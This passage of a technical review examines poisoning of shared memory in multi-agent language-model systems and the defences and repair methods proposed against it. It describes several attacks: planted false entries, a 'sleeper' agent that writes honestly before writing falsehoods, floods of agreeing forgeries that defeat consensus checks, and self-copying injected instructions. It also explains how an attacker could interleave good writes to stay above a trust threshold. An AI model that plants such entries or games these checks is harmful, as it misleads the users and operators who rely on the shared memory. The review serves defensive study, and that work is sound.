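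After a hostile start, the summaries scored 0.085 on average and none reached 0.5, so an operator who scanned only the stored summaries would have found nothing to remove. But the agents that read them wrote replies that averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. Wang and colleagues explain that a summary can drop the insults but keep the conflict, for example by reporting that the discussion "has become heated". They call this memory laundering.

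Part of the difference came from messages the agents could read directly. When they saw only the summary, the gap between hostile and constructive discussions fell from 0.140 to 0.097. By the study's other measure, the average over all messages from agents other than the first, the summary alone raised toxicity by 0.012. The effect also depended on the model, since the original gap was just 0.015 on Llama-3.1-8B. The study therefore shows that laundering happens, but we can't infer much from it about how strong the effect would be in another system.

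Cleaning worked much better before the system wrote the summary. Rewriting the summaries left a gap of 0.086, while removing toxic text from each message before the system stored or summarised it reduced the gap to 0.0004. A detector can still find the insults at that earlier stage. However, the comparison is biased towards early cleaning, which also cleaned the messages that later agents read directly.

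A false refund rule would be harder to filter than hostility because a toxicity detector could find nothing to flag, even in the original wording. As with source labels, any filtering should come before the system condenses the text.

### Harm without an attacker

An honest entry can also mislead agents if they apply it to the wrong case. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. For example, one user asks how many patients came in last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent reuses the first user's definition and gives the wrong number.

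The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They fall into three types:

- Some change the meaning of a term, such as counting microbiology cultures as lab tests.
- Some change how the agent presents or processes a result, such as rounding a cost.
- Some change the procedure, such as counting each patient once instead of counting every treatment.

They tested two shared memories for agents that query hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU) and one shared conversation history for an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace. All ran on GPT-4o. Each convention was paired with up to three later tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, and each pair ran three times. The table shows how often the earlier exchange spoiled the later task, first with the store as it was and then with a program that cleaned each exchange before saving it:

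| Tasks spoiled (%) | Raw store | Cleaned before saving |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 60 | 41 |
| eICU | 71 | 33 |
| Slack | 57 | 6 |

These figures measure what happens once an agent retrieves an entry that was written in good faith but doesn't suit the task, not how often ordinary use causes errors. Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to conflict with the later tasks and chose tasks on related subjects. In the hospital tests, the agent retrieved four of the five entries in memory, so it was very likely to read the convention.

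Attack experiments need to account for this effect. Ahn and Chang compared their attacked team with one that had no attacker. A stricter control would have an ordinary user save an equally relevant exchange containing a rule that was honest but applied only locally. If a planted entry lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points and the honest one lowered it by 55, the attacker's deception would account for only 5 of the 60 points.

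The comparison has to use the same outcome on both sides. In MINJA's patient swap, the attack counted as successful only if the agent used one particular wrong patient's data, which an honest convention would hardly ever cause. The 60% and 71% for the hospital databases include any wrong or missing answer, so subtracting them from MINJA's 57% would not be valid.

The cleaning program, called Sanitized Shared Interaction, uses a model to remove local conventions from an exchange and keep what other users could need. If it can't separate the two, it saves nothing. It worked well on Slack, where the conventions appeared only in conversation. The hospital memories also stored the code used to answer each question, and the program removed the convention from the text but often left it in the code.

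In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, without its sign. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaner deleted the user's request but left the code in memory. When a later user asked for the change from the first reading to the last, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

Conventions that changed a whole procedure were the hardest to remove. On MIMIC-III, they spoiled 44% of tasks before cleaning and 41% after. A counting method can shape an entire program, while a rounding rule may occupy only one line of code. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much useful content the cleaner also removed.

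Most users would not have noticed these failures. With the raw eICU memory, 98% of the spoiled tasks produced a confident wrong answer and 2% produced no answer. An investigator would find no attacker's account to block, and deleting the entry would remove a rule that its author still needs.

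## Checks on what enters and leaves shared memory

The hospital rule about "last year" caused errors only when the memory supplied it to a different user's agent. Limiting the rule to its author would have prevented those errors without deleting anything. Designers can also check an entry before the system stores it, block writers with a bad record, or compare retrieved entries before an agent uses them.

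A check made when an agent writes to shared memory has only one opportunity to stop a false entry, but a check on reading must catch that entry every time an agent retrieves it. In their review of attacks on agent teams, Yang and colleagues write that a defence can act only on what it can observe, and can prevent harm only if it acts before the harm becomes irreversible.

### Limiting who can read an entry

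Most memory systems assume one user, one conversation and one agent, according to *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The paper treats shared memory as a database problem and presents a system called MemClaw, which adds five things to ordinary search:

- limits on which agents can see an entry;
- enforcement of the operator's policies;
- correct handling of time, so that agents don't rely on outdated entries;
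- rules for synchronising what different agents read and write;
- guaranteed provenance.

Restricting which agents can read an entry limits how many a falsehood can reach, but doesn't make it less convincing to those that can still read it. If only the support team can read the false refund rule, it won't reach the agents that pay suppliers, but it can still mislead every support agent.

Enforcing such limits is also difficult. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by people with different access rights, found no method that consistently gave useful answers while preventing both unauthorised access and the return of deleted information. Dedicated memory systems did not consistently beat simpler ones. An agent has to check, for every fact it retrieves, whether the person asking may have it and whether an earlier deletion request covers it.

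*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids a common store. Its agents have different owners, keep private memories and exchange single items on request. The sender can pass on an item unchanged, remove sensitive details or refuse. If the item is a program, the sender can run it and return only the result. The receiver checks what arrives and keeps accepted items apart from its main memory. Each agent also keeps a signed log of exchanges and uses it to rate the others.

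The researchers compared this with a fully shared memory, where 100% of the private information leaked and 100% of the injection attempts succeeded. With AEP, both figures were 0%. The paper gives few details of this comparison. The researchers count an injection as successful once the content enters an agent's context or memory, even if the agent then answers correctly. Almost anything an attacker writes to a fully shared memory would meet that definition, so the 100% injection success rate doesn't show how often the team would have failed.

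The other tests are more informative. Wang and colleagues built networks of 4, 16 and 64 honest agents and added two malicious ones to each. With AEP, no injections succeeded in the smallest network and 4.1% to 5.4% succeeded in the largest. When the researchers removed the safety check from the 16-agent network, injection success rose from 0% to 100%. The agents still had separate memories, so separation alone gave little protection against injection.

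In another test, malicious agents supplied plausible but false claims with no suspicious instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a content check can't reliably remove such claims. Even so, when 40% of the agents were malicious, the task score fell by 3.5% with AEP, compared with 35% when agents broadcast their requests. The ratings seem to explain much of the difference, because the share of contacts involving malicious agents fell from 50% early in the run to zero later. But avoiding an agent doesn't remove the false claims it has already supplied.

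AEP didn't make the agents less useful in these tests. In the largest network, agents using AEP scored 99.7 out of 100 on coding tasks, while agents that contacted known partners directly scored 34.2. The AEP agents used about four times as many tokens. The injection tests included reworded attacks, but Wang and colleagues report no tests in which the attacker adapted to AEP's checks or built up a good rating first.

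### Does the source support the entry?

Some memory systems choose what to store by scoring how relevant, novel or recent it is. Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *ConsistencyGate* why such scores can't detect falsehoods. If a conversation mentions that Alice graduated in 2012 and the model records 2015, the wrong note is just as relevant, novel and recent as the right one would be.

Their system instead gives a model the source and the proposed entry, and asks how strongly the source supports it, from 0 to 1. It asks *K* times and averages the scores *s*:

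$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

The recommended setting is five scores and a threshold of 0.7. The system stores an entry with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.80, but not one with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.62.

Zhang and Li tested this on a single agent with equal numbers of true facts and versions with one wrong detail. Two of their test sets use existing long conversations, and the third uses short artificial texts. The counts below follow from their published rates for Qwen2.5-32B:

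| Test set | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam (conversations) | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| MSC-Contam (conversations) | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |
| MemContam (artificial texts) | 1,000 of 1,000 | About 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |

Without the check, the false share would be 50% in every row. In the set with a false share of 36.7%, more than half the false facts still got into memory. On LoCoMo-Contam, the check stopped 70% of the false facts but also rejected 42% of the true ones. Zhang and Li explain that the conversations often only imply a fact or spread it over many turns. Llama-3.3-70B did better on this set, with a false share of 19.0% and 68% of the true facts stored. Zhang and Li treat the result on artificial texts as an upper limit.

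The conversation tests may have been too easy. The correct version of each fact was already in memory, so the system could consult it when judging the false version. A falsehood about something not yet in memory would be harder to reject.

These tests included no attacker, only errors like those a model makes when it takes notes. An attacker can also write the source. A forged policy fully supports its own false rule, so this kind of check would probably accept it. The check could still help in the refund case, where the source contained only a customer's claim and the summary turned it into a rule. A strict comparison with the original conversation could catch that change if the system still has the conversation.

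### An attacker who behaves well first

An agent's past behaviour might help identify false entries that can't be detected from their content. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. Consistent writes raise the score, while contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it. The system blocks agents with scores below 0.3 from writing or deleting.

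In the experiments, the score is a Bayesian estimate based on α, the evidence of good behaviour, and β, the evidence of bad behaviour:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A new agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.667. Suppose every write adds 1 to one of the two counts. After 100 good writes, the score is 102/103, or 0.990. One false write lowers it to 102/104, or 0.981. Even after 100 false writes, it is 102/203, or 0.50, and the agent can still write.

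Bhardwaj tested an attacker of this kind, a "sleeper" that worked normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for another 100. Its score ended at 0.249, below the threshold, so the system must count bad behaviour more heavily than my illustration does. The paper gives a different formula too, in which agents start at 1.0. If the score can't exceed 1, the sleeper's first contradictory write lowers it only to 0.99, and the system blocks the agent after about 84 such writes.

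Both calculations suggest that the score reacts too slowly to stop a small attack. Ahn and Chang's insider planted at most three records, but under the one-count rule even a new agent could store four false entries before its score fell below 0.3. An attacker who knew the rule could also mix good writes with false ones. If a false write counted three times as much as a good one, two good writes for each false one would keep the score around 0.4.

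Ten agents each performed 200 operations in the test. Honest agents ended with scores of about 0.945, an agent that wrote falsehoods from the start ended with 0.048, and the system blocked no honest agents. Bhardwaj measured only the scores, not whether other agents retrieved or followed the false entries, so there is no attack success rate to compare before and after. The sleeper also did not try to stay above the threshold.

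The system records who created each entry, so an operator can find everything a blocked agent wrote. But trust scores don't yet affect how the memory ranks search results. The false entries the sleeper wrote while it was trusted therefore stay as easy to retrieve as before.

### Comparing entries after retrieval

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that looks for disagreement among the entries an agent has just retrieved. The model reasons from each entry separately, and the software drops any entry whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. For example, if four old refund cases lead to "ask a manager" and a fifth leads to "pay now", the fifth is the outlier. A-MemGuard also stores a lesson about each anomaly to guide later decisions.

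A-MemGuard's consensus check works only if most of the retrieved entries are right. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that use few entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with forgeries that agree with each other. Agents can produce the same effect by copying a falsehood into new entries. Chen and colleagues ended up with a store of 159 false entries and one true one, where a consensus check would tend to remove the true one. If the software retrieves only one entry, there is nothing to compare it with, and the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, skips the check.

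When Ahad and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on some of their forged company policies, it missed half of them and blocked eight of ten genuine documents. It may have blocked the genuine ones because policies on different subjects also lead to different conclusions, so a useful document can look like an outlier. With only ten documents, the true rate of wrongful blocking could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but even 44% would make a policy library close to useless.

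A later test seems much more favourable. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tried a simplified version that compares the agent's answer with the model's answer without memory, and uses the memory-free answer if they differ. With one false entry in a store of about 20, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials, compared with 93.3% of 15 trials without a defence on a smaller store.

However, the questions were about the internal rules of an invented company. The model couldn't know these rules, so its answer without memory differed from the attacker's, which Sharma says is why the check worked. A genuine company rule should trigger the check for the same reason, leaving the agent unable to use its memory. Sharma doesn't report this version's accuracy on harmless questions, so the 3.8% may come with a large loss of accuracy on them.

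*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. But the survey describes A-MemGuard as a check before storage and attributes it to different authors than the other papers do, so its figures are hard to rely on.

Comparing retrieved entries also doesn't reveal how they reached the agent. One agent may write a private note for its own task, and the system may later move it to shared memory, where an agent on another task finds it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MAPLE-Guard, a defence that checks the private write, the move to shared memory, the retrieval and any later reuse by other agents. For example, a support agent's note about an exception for one customer could be harmless in private but misleading as a shared rule. A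 check when the note moves might catch this even if the note passed a check when it was first written. The survey gives no success rates for MAPLE-Guard, so it isn't clear how well the defence works or how many useful notes it blocks.

### What SMSR guarantees

Sharma's own defence, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), puts a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed. First, a trusted server signs each entry with a code computed from its text, session and time using a secret key. The software ignores entries without a valid code. Attackers who could write to the database but didn't have the key succeeded 93–100% of the time without the signatures and never with them.

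A signature shows that an entry came through the approved write path, not that it is true. A customer who plants a claim in an ordinary conversation gets a valid signature, because the agent signs what it saves. SMSR deals with these entries when somebody asks a question:

1. The software retrieves the 20 most similar signed entries.
2. It picks five at random, and the model answers from those five.
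3. It repeats the draw and the answer until it has five answers.
4. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
5. The system returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries is false, the chance that a draw leaves it out is

$$\frac{\binom{19}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{15}{20}=0.75$$

Each answer therefore has a 25% chance of resting partly on the false entry. In the worst case, the model follows the false entry whenever it appears. The chance that at least three of five answers are malicious is then

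$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}0.25^i\,0.75^{5-i}\approx0.104$$

This 10.4% is what Sharma calls the certificate. It limits how often malicious answers form a majority, under the following conditions:

- The attacker has no more than the assumed number of entries among the candidates, which is one of 20 here.
- The key stays secret, and every write goes through the signing server.
- The software makes each draw at random and independently of the others.
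- The judge labels the answers correctly, and an answer based only on genuine entries is never malicious.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries or the number of candidates falls:

| False entries | Candidates | Guaranteed maximum (%) | Measured attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40.2 | Not tested |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4 | Not tested |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
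| 3 | 13 | 94.5 | 92.7 |

With 20 candidates, an attacker who plants three entries, as Ahn and Chang's insider does, could succeed more than two-thirds of the time without violating the guarantee. To keep the guaranteed limit on the attacker's success rate near 10%, an operator needs about 19 candidates for each false entry and has to know in advance how many false entries to expect. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and removing near-duplicates.

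The published procedure also doesn't quite match the theorem, which is about a majority, because the system returns the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one "neither" produce a tie. If the system resolved ties in the attacker's favour, two affected draws could be enough for the malicious answer to win, and the worst case would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. Making malicious answers lose ties would solve this.

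The judge is a bigger problem because each test question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one, and a company's system wouldn't normally know either. If its judge could reliably recognise a malicious answer, the system could discard that answer instead of holding a vote. Grouping answers by meaning wouldn't require this knowledge, but Sharma didn't test it. The system needs some way to group differently worded answers, because the attacker's answers tend to use the same words while honest answers vary. In a single round of 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 14 when Sharma counted votes by identical wording and on two when the count used the judge's labels.

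The same odds apply to true entries as to false ones. If one of the 20 candidates contains the correct rule, a majority of the answers will draw on it only 10.4% of the time. The agent would then usually have to rely on what it learned in training or admit that it doesn't know. Accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but this seems to be a difference of one question out of 20, measured with a smaller store. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one.

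The attack succeeded in 36 of 450 trials against SMSR and 17 of 450 against the simplified A-MemGuard. Sharma describes the two defenses as comparable because the confidence intervals for these rates overlap, but chance would rarely produce a difference this large if the trials were independent (p ≈ 0.007). The simplified check did better on this attack, though its harm to useful memory was not measured. SMSR's advantage is that its limit holds whatever the false entry contains, as long as the conditions are met.

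Sharma also presents a theorem that no fixed filter can guarantee protection if it judges entries only by their content. This is too strong as stated, since a filter that rejects everything would stop every attack, but it is more convincing for filters that have to accept new, legitimate policies. In the tests, 87–100% of attacks still succeeded against a filter for suspicious words and unusual text. *MemLineage* points out that honest summaries of poisoned sources also get past such filters.

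The attacker in Sharma's model knows how the agent and its retrieval work but not the secret key. The experiments didn't include an attacker who tried to fool the judge, which Sharma acknowledges as a possible weakness. In a more realistic attack, where someone talked to the agent and the agent itself stored the false claim, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%. All these tests used a single agent. In a team where one agent writes to another's memory, the system would also have to sign the first agent's output, which Sharma leaves for future work.

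The limit applies to one question at a time, and SMSR leaves the false entry in the store even when the vote goes against it. If the attack had an independent 8% chance of success on each relevant question, it would succeed at least once in ten such questions about 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

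## Repairing a team after a false entry has been used

Preventive defences still let some attacks through. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of planting instructions in a six-agent system, and four changes to the system's design cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 4.2% success rate has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 tries. By the time somebody notices a false entry, the team may have used it to answer customers, call tools and write new entries.

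### When a restart is enough

If the falsehood travelled only in messages, an operator can often repair the team in three steps:

1. Block the agent or document that the falsehood came from.
2. Discard the context of every agent that may have read it.
3. Run the task again from the original request.

The first step is easy to neglect when the source is a document, and the restarted agents will then read that document again. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind on teams running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, PDF or e-mail. The first agent to read it copies the instruction into its own message, and the next agent does the same. The last agent might give the user a malicious link, for example, but it hides the instruction from the user. When agents could read only part of the earlier conversation, an instruction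 that didn't copy itself often failed to get past the second agent.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent had a private memory, from which the software retrieved three memories at a time based on importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o rated the infecting text 1.94 out of 10 for importance, and the infection died out after three turns because more important memories were retrieved instead. When the researchers added an instruction for any model rating the text to give it the highest score, GPT-4o rated it 10 and the infection reached every agent, in about five turns with 10 agents and about eleven with 50.

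In the first version, the infection disappeared without any repair, although the text presumably stayed in the agents' memories. In the second version, blocking the first agent would not have helped the others, because they kept getting the instruction from their own memories.

A restarted team can be attacked the same way again. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, labelling each message with its author's name reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combining these labels with a special symbol that marks text from other agents stopped every attack. But the symbol alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers adapted their method, after which 76% of attempts succeeded.

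A restart is enough only if the false message left nothing in storage and had no effect outside the team. Before declaring the team clean, the operator therefore has to check every place the message could have been saved, including saved successes, automatic summaries, private notes and open tickets. If the software saved the conversation, the message is now a poisoned entry there too. Effects outside the team have to be handled separately. In one version of Prompt Infection, one agent fetched personal records and another wrote code to send them to the attacker, who would still have them after any restart.

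### Repairing a discussion without restarting it

Restarting also discards the honest agents' work, which may be expensive in a long task. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, try to keep most of it. Their system examines a discussion after three rounds and works as follows:

1. It draws a graph with one node for each agent in each round. Links run from a node to the same agent's next round and to any agent that used its message.
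2. A small model scores each response for risk, and the three riskiest nodes become starting points.
3. A trained "inspector" model explores outwards from these nodes. It reads the messages, memories and tool results there, and decides which neighbours to add and when to stop.
4. A language model judges whether each collected node is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
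5. The system treats harmful nodes with no harmful predecessor as sources. It corrects these, for example by cleaning a memory, and reruns everything downstream of them.

These are the results for teams with randomly chosen links between agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Attack | Agents misled, no defence (%) | With PropGuard (%) | Tasks defended, no defence (%) | With PropGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
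| Injected instructions (CSQA questions) | 44.7 | 18.3 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
| Manipulated tool results | 48.3 | 7.3 | 51.7 | 96.7 |
| Poisoned memories | 45.7 | 7.7 | 53.3 | 93.3 |

Yan and colleagues also tried cutting off the suspicious nodes instead of correcting the sources. This defended a smaller share of tasks against all three attacks, at 76.7%, 86.7% and 85.0%. The published percentages fit 60 tasks per condition, so the gap for poisoned memories would be five tasks, which could be due to chance. But correction did better against all three attacks, plausibly because cutting off a misled agent also removes whatever it got right.

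In one case with poisoned memories, the three agents with the highest risk scores were honest ones that had been persuaded. Removing them would have left all the agents whose memories the attacker had poisoned in the team. The inspector traced the messages back and identified all the true sources, but also wrongly flagged one innocent agent. The system then cleaned the poisoned memories, had the innocent agent answer again, and reran the later steps, after which the team gave the right answer.

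PropGuard was scored only on the discussion it repaired. The researchers didn't give the team another task with the cleaned memories, so the results provide little evidence about whether the problem would recur.

### One poisoned preference, step by step

Repairing a stored falsehood requires tracing its effects through memory as well as messages. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed dependency-guided rollback repair for this purpose in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Before the repair can start, somebody must identify the poisoned entry, for instance by running the team without it, as in the forged-policy study. The agent's software must also have logged which earlier items each step used.

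Suppose a shop's memory contains the false entry "This customer pays up to €200 for running shoes", when the customer's real limit is €80. The customer asks for a recommendation and wants delivery by Friday. The table shows what the agent produces and what the method is meant to do with it:

| Item | Content | Rests on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entry | Pays up to €200 | | Delete |
| Claim | The budget is €200 | Poisoned entry | Discard and replay |
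| Plan | Search for shoes up to €200 | Claim | Discard and replay |
| Search result | A list headed by a €189 pair | Plan | Search again |
| Answer | Buy the €189 pair | Claim, search result | Write again |
| First derived entry | Usual budget is €200 | Claim | Quarantine |
| Second derived entry | Wants delivery by Friday | Claim, customer's message | Keep |
| Older entry | Wears size 42 | Earlier order | Keep |

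The method first builds a graph with an arrow from each item to whatever used it. It then follows the arrows from the poisoned entry. An item that merely came later isn't suspect, so the method never reaches the shoe size. If *F* is the set of identified poisoned entries and *P* is the set of reached items with independent support, the items that need repair are

$$A=\text{Reach}(F)\setminus P$$

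The second derived entry belongs to *P* because the customer's own message supports it. The method then uses fixed rules to choose what to delete, quarantine or replay. To save work, it replays only the affected steps that could influence the final answer, in their original order and using the repaired memory. If the log contains the step that wrote the poisoned entry, the method also replays that step to produce a corrected replacement.

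Repair sometimes requires replaying tool calls. In one test case, a poisoned entry raised StoreC's price for a product to $88.67, so the agent recommended StoreB at $66.95. Deleting the entry wasn't enough to correct the answer, because the agent still needed StoreC's real price. One repair method ran the price comparison again, found the real price of $63.99 and recommended StoreC. Every other method in the study failed this case.

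Several of the rules are too lenient to use against an attacker. They keep a claim or plan if at least one of its sources is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of it. If the agent had claimed "size 42, budget €200" and cited both entries, the false budget would have been kept because the shoe size was genuine. The rules also trust any entry that nobody has identified as faulty, so an attacker can plant two false entries and use the undetected one to support conclusions drawn from the other.

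To be quarantined, a derived entry must also still contain a number, identifier, date or status term that came from the fault. "Usual budget is €200" meets this condition, but if the poisoned preference had been for red shoes, "usually buys red" would apparently stay in use.

### A right answer now and a wrong one later

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all with GPT-4o. They planted four kinds of fault:

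- 42 cases had a poisoned entry with a false value.
- 34 had a stale entry that the agent should have replaced.
- 34 had an entry about a different user.
- 40 had a summary that misreported its sources.

They counted a case as recovered if the new answer contained all the expected facts and nothing from the fault. For each recovered case, they started a fresh agent with only the repaired memory, asked the last question again and checked whether the failure returned. The fourth column in the table below is calculated from their published rates.

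| Method | Recovered (%) | Recurrence among recovered cases (%) | Cases right both times (of 150) | Genuine entries kept (%) | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete retrieved entries | 34.0 | 43.1 | 29 | 78.9 | 4.05 |
| Reset the whole memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 49 | 0 | 4.03 |
| Repair the log, leave the memory | 60.7 | 34.1 | 60 | 99.7 | 4.69 |
| LLM-judge repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 102 | 100 | 9.80 |
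| Rollback repair | 85.3 | 26.6 | 94 | 100 | 5.70 |
| Rollback, replaying every replayable step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 117 | 100 | 24.01 |

In LLM-judge repair, a model reads the log, the faulty entries and the wrong answer, then writes its own repair plan. The two simplest methods did badly because they removed information the agent needed but left earlier false claims in the log.

Rollback repair had the highest immediate recovery rate, but LLM-judge repair had more cases that were right both times. Chance could account for either difference. Replaying everything had a clearer advantage, at 117 cases compared with 94, but it took more than four times as many model calls. An operator who checked only the first new answer would have found the two versions of rollback almost equally good and chosen the one that used fewer model calls.

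Recurrence depended heavily on the type of fault. Rollback repair recovered 34 of the 42 poisoned cases, and none of those failed on reuse. It recovered 32 of the 34 stale cases, but 25 of those failed on reuse. The researchers created stale faults by restoring an outdated entry and removing the newer one, so deleting the outdated entry can leave the memory with neither version. Because a missing fact also counts as recurrence, some of the 25 failures may be gaps in memory rather than the return of old information.

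The perfect result for poisoned entries may not hold in a real attack. Wang and colleagues changed the stored entry but left the user's conversation as it was, so when the method replayed the step that wrote the entry, the agent could read the true information and store it correctly. In the refund case from the first section, the false rule came from the conversation itself. Replaying that step would show the agent the customer's claim again, and the agent might write the same rule. An engineer would have to remove or mark the original source before the replay.

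Deleting every poisoned entry may also fail to correct the answer. A second test used 50 cases, most of which had two to four poisoned entries. Rollback repair recovered 68.0% of the cases, and LLM-judge repair recovered 26.0%. In one case, three entries gave the same wrong name for a button. LLM-judge repair deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong name.

Results on other models suggest that rollback repair's higher recurrence rate isn't inherent to the method. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, 9.1% of the cases recovered by rollback repair failed on reuse, compared with 10.8% for LLM-judge repair. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. Each configuration ran only once.

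The benchmark hardly tested the clean-up of derived entries. The method examined 143 derived entries, of which 141 had trusted support, and quarantined none. One likely reason is that the method counts the user's messages as trusted support, and most entries trace back to a user's request. This rule is dangerous in a shared memory where any customer may be the attacker.

### What the repair takes for granted

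Rollback repair also works only if someone else has already found the poisoned entry. In the forged-policy study, the removal test found the document in 87.5% of the cases where the harm could be reproduced. If an operator found poisoned entries at that rate and then repaired 81% of the cases where it found them, as Wang and colleagues did, about 71% of all cases would end with a correct answer. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different systems.

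The method can't reverse actions taken outside the system. If the shop's agent had already ordered the €189 shoes, somebody would have to cancel the order or return the shoes. Replaying a payment step may even make the payment twice. Wang and colleagues therefore require tools that the system can reset, repeat safely or counteract. The method also doesn't correct wrong answers given earlier in the conversation, so the shop would have to tell the customer about them separately.

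All these tests repaired the work of a single agent. In a team with shared memory, a billing agent and a support agent may both have relied on the same false entry in different tasks, so the graph would have to combine their logs. PropGuard traces a falsehood between agents and rollback repair traces it through stored entries, but neither study tested both kinds of tracing together over several tasks.

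### Withdrawing everything before rebuilding

Rollback repair keeps a derived entry in use if the entry has other support. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It immediately withdraws the faulty entry and everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from unaffected sources, and returns an entry to use only after it passes a set of tests. Skipping the initial withdrawal cut repair time by almost half but let agents use every affected entry during the repair.

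In tests of six existing memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Graphiti, between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected entries remained available to agents after source entries were deleted, corrected or made outdated. Over 92% of later actions still used invalid information. MemoRepair reduced both figures to zero, but its design guarantees this result if the record of which entries led to which is complete.

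After a faulty source was deleted, MemoRepair rebuilt 22.4% of the withdrawn entries for which it had a repair procedure on one benchmark, and only 5.1% on the other. When the researchers supplied a correct replacement for the source, it rebuilt 45.1% and 33.1%. An engineer who knows the true refund limit should therefore enter it as a correction, because deleting the false rule leaves the system with less to rebuild from.

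Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses which items are worth the cost. Each item *i* has a value *w* and a cost *c*, and λ sets how much cost matters. The system sets *x* to 1 for items it rebuilds and 0 for the rest, in order to maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i\quad\text{with }x_i\le x_j\text{ whenever }i\text{ needs }j$$

Suppose λ is 0.3, as the researchers set it. A summary with value 1 and cost 5 scores 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, so it isn't worth rebuilding by itself. A procedure with value 4 and cost 2 scores 3.4 but depends on the summary. Together they score 2.9, so the system rebuilds both. In the tests, this selection recovered at least 91% of what attempting every possible repair recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

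The need for complete provenance is a serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues deleted some of the recorded links at random and measured how many affected entries stayed in use:

| Missing links (%) | Affected entries still in use (%) | 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁹ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 34.2 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 61.8 | 62.3 |

The last column is the chance that at least one link is missing from a chain of 19, where *p* is the share of links lost. It fits the measurements closely, although the real graphs also branch. One missing link hides everything that depends on it, so an operator whose log is 99% complete would still leave more than one in six affected entries available to agents, although Zhao and colleagues call the decline graceful. An attacker who can delete log records could hide even more entries by removing the first link after the poisoned one.

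Some teams also train a model on their stored work, and cleaning the store doesn't change what that model has learned. In a test with a fine-tuned model, MemoRepair's clean-up of the store raised suppression of the invalid material only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adding a method that makes the model unlearn selected material raised it to 86.4%. Retraining the model on valid material raised it to 91.8%, but took 8.4 times as much computing as unlearning.

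### A snapshot can preserve the poison

An operator with poor logs may prefer to restore an earlier copy of the memory. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for failed updates. It saves a snapshot of which version of each entry is in use before an update, and restores the whole snapshot if a separate detector reports a fault. This is safer than undoing one entry when an update has changed several linked records. In the tests, undoing a single entry left some memories only partly restored, while MemTxn restored the full saved state without a list of the changed records.

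Restoring a snapshot removes a false entry only if the snapshot was taken before the entry was planted. Suppose a customer plants the false refund rule on 2 March, the support team saves 200 entries a day, and an engineer discovers the rule on 23 March. The snapshot from 22 March contains the rule and any entries derived from it, so restoring that snapshot would bring them back. Restoring the snapshot from 1 March would remove them, but it would also remove 21 days of work, or 4,200 entries, most of them probably genuine.

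Unlike tracing, restoring a snapshot from before the first false entry removes every derived entry from the store, including those whose links are missing from the log. The engineer only needs to know when the first false entry arrived. MemTxn keeps the versions it removes from use, so somebody could check the genuine ones and put them back. Restoring the snapshot won't help for long, though, if an agent still has the falsehood in its own notes or can read the original source again.

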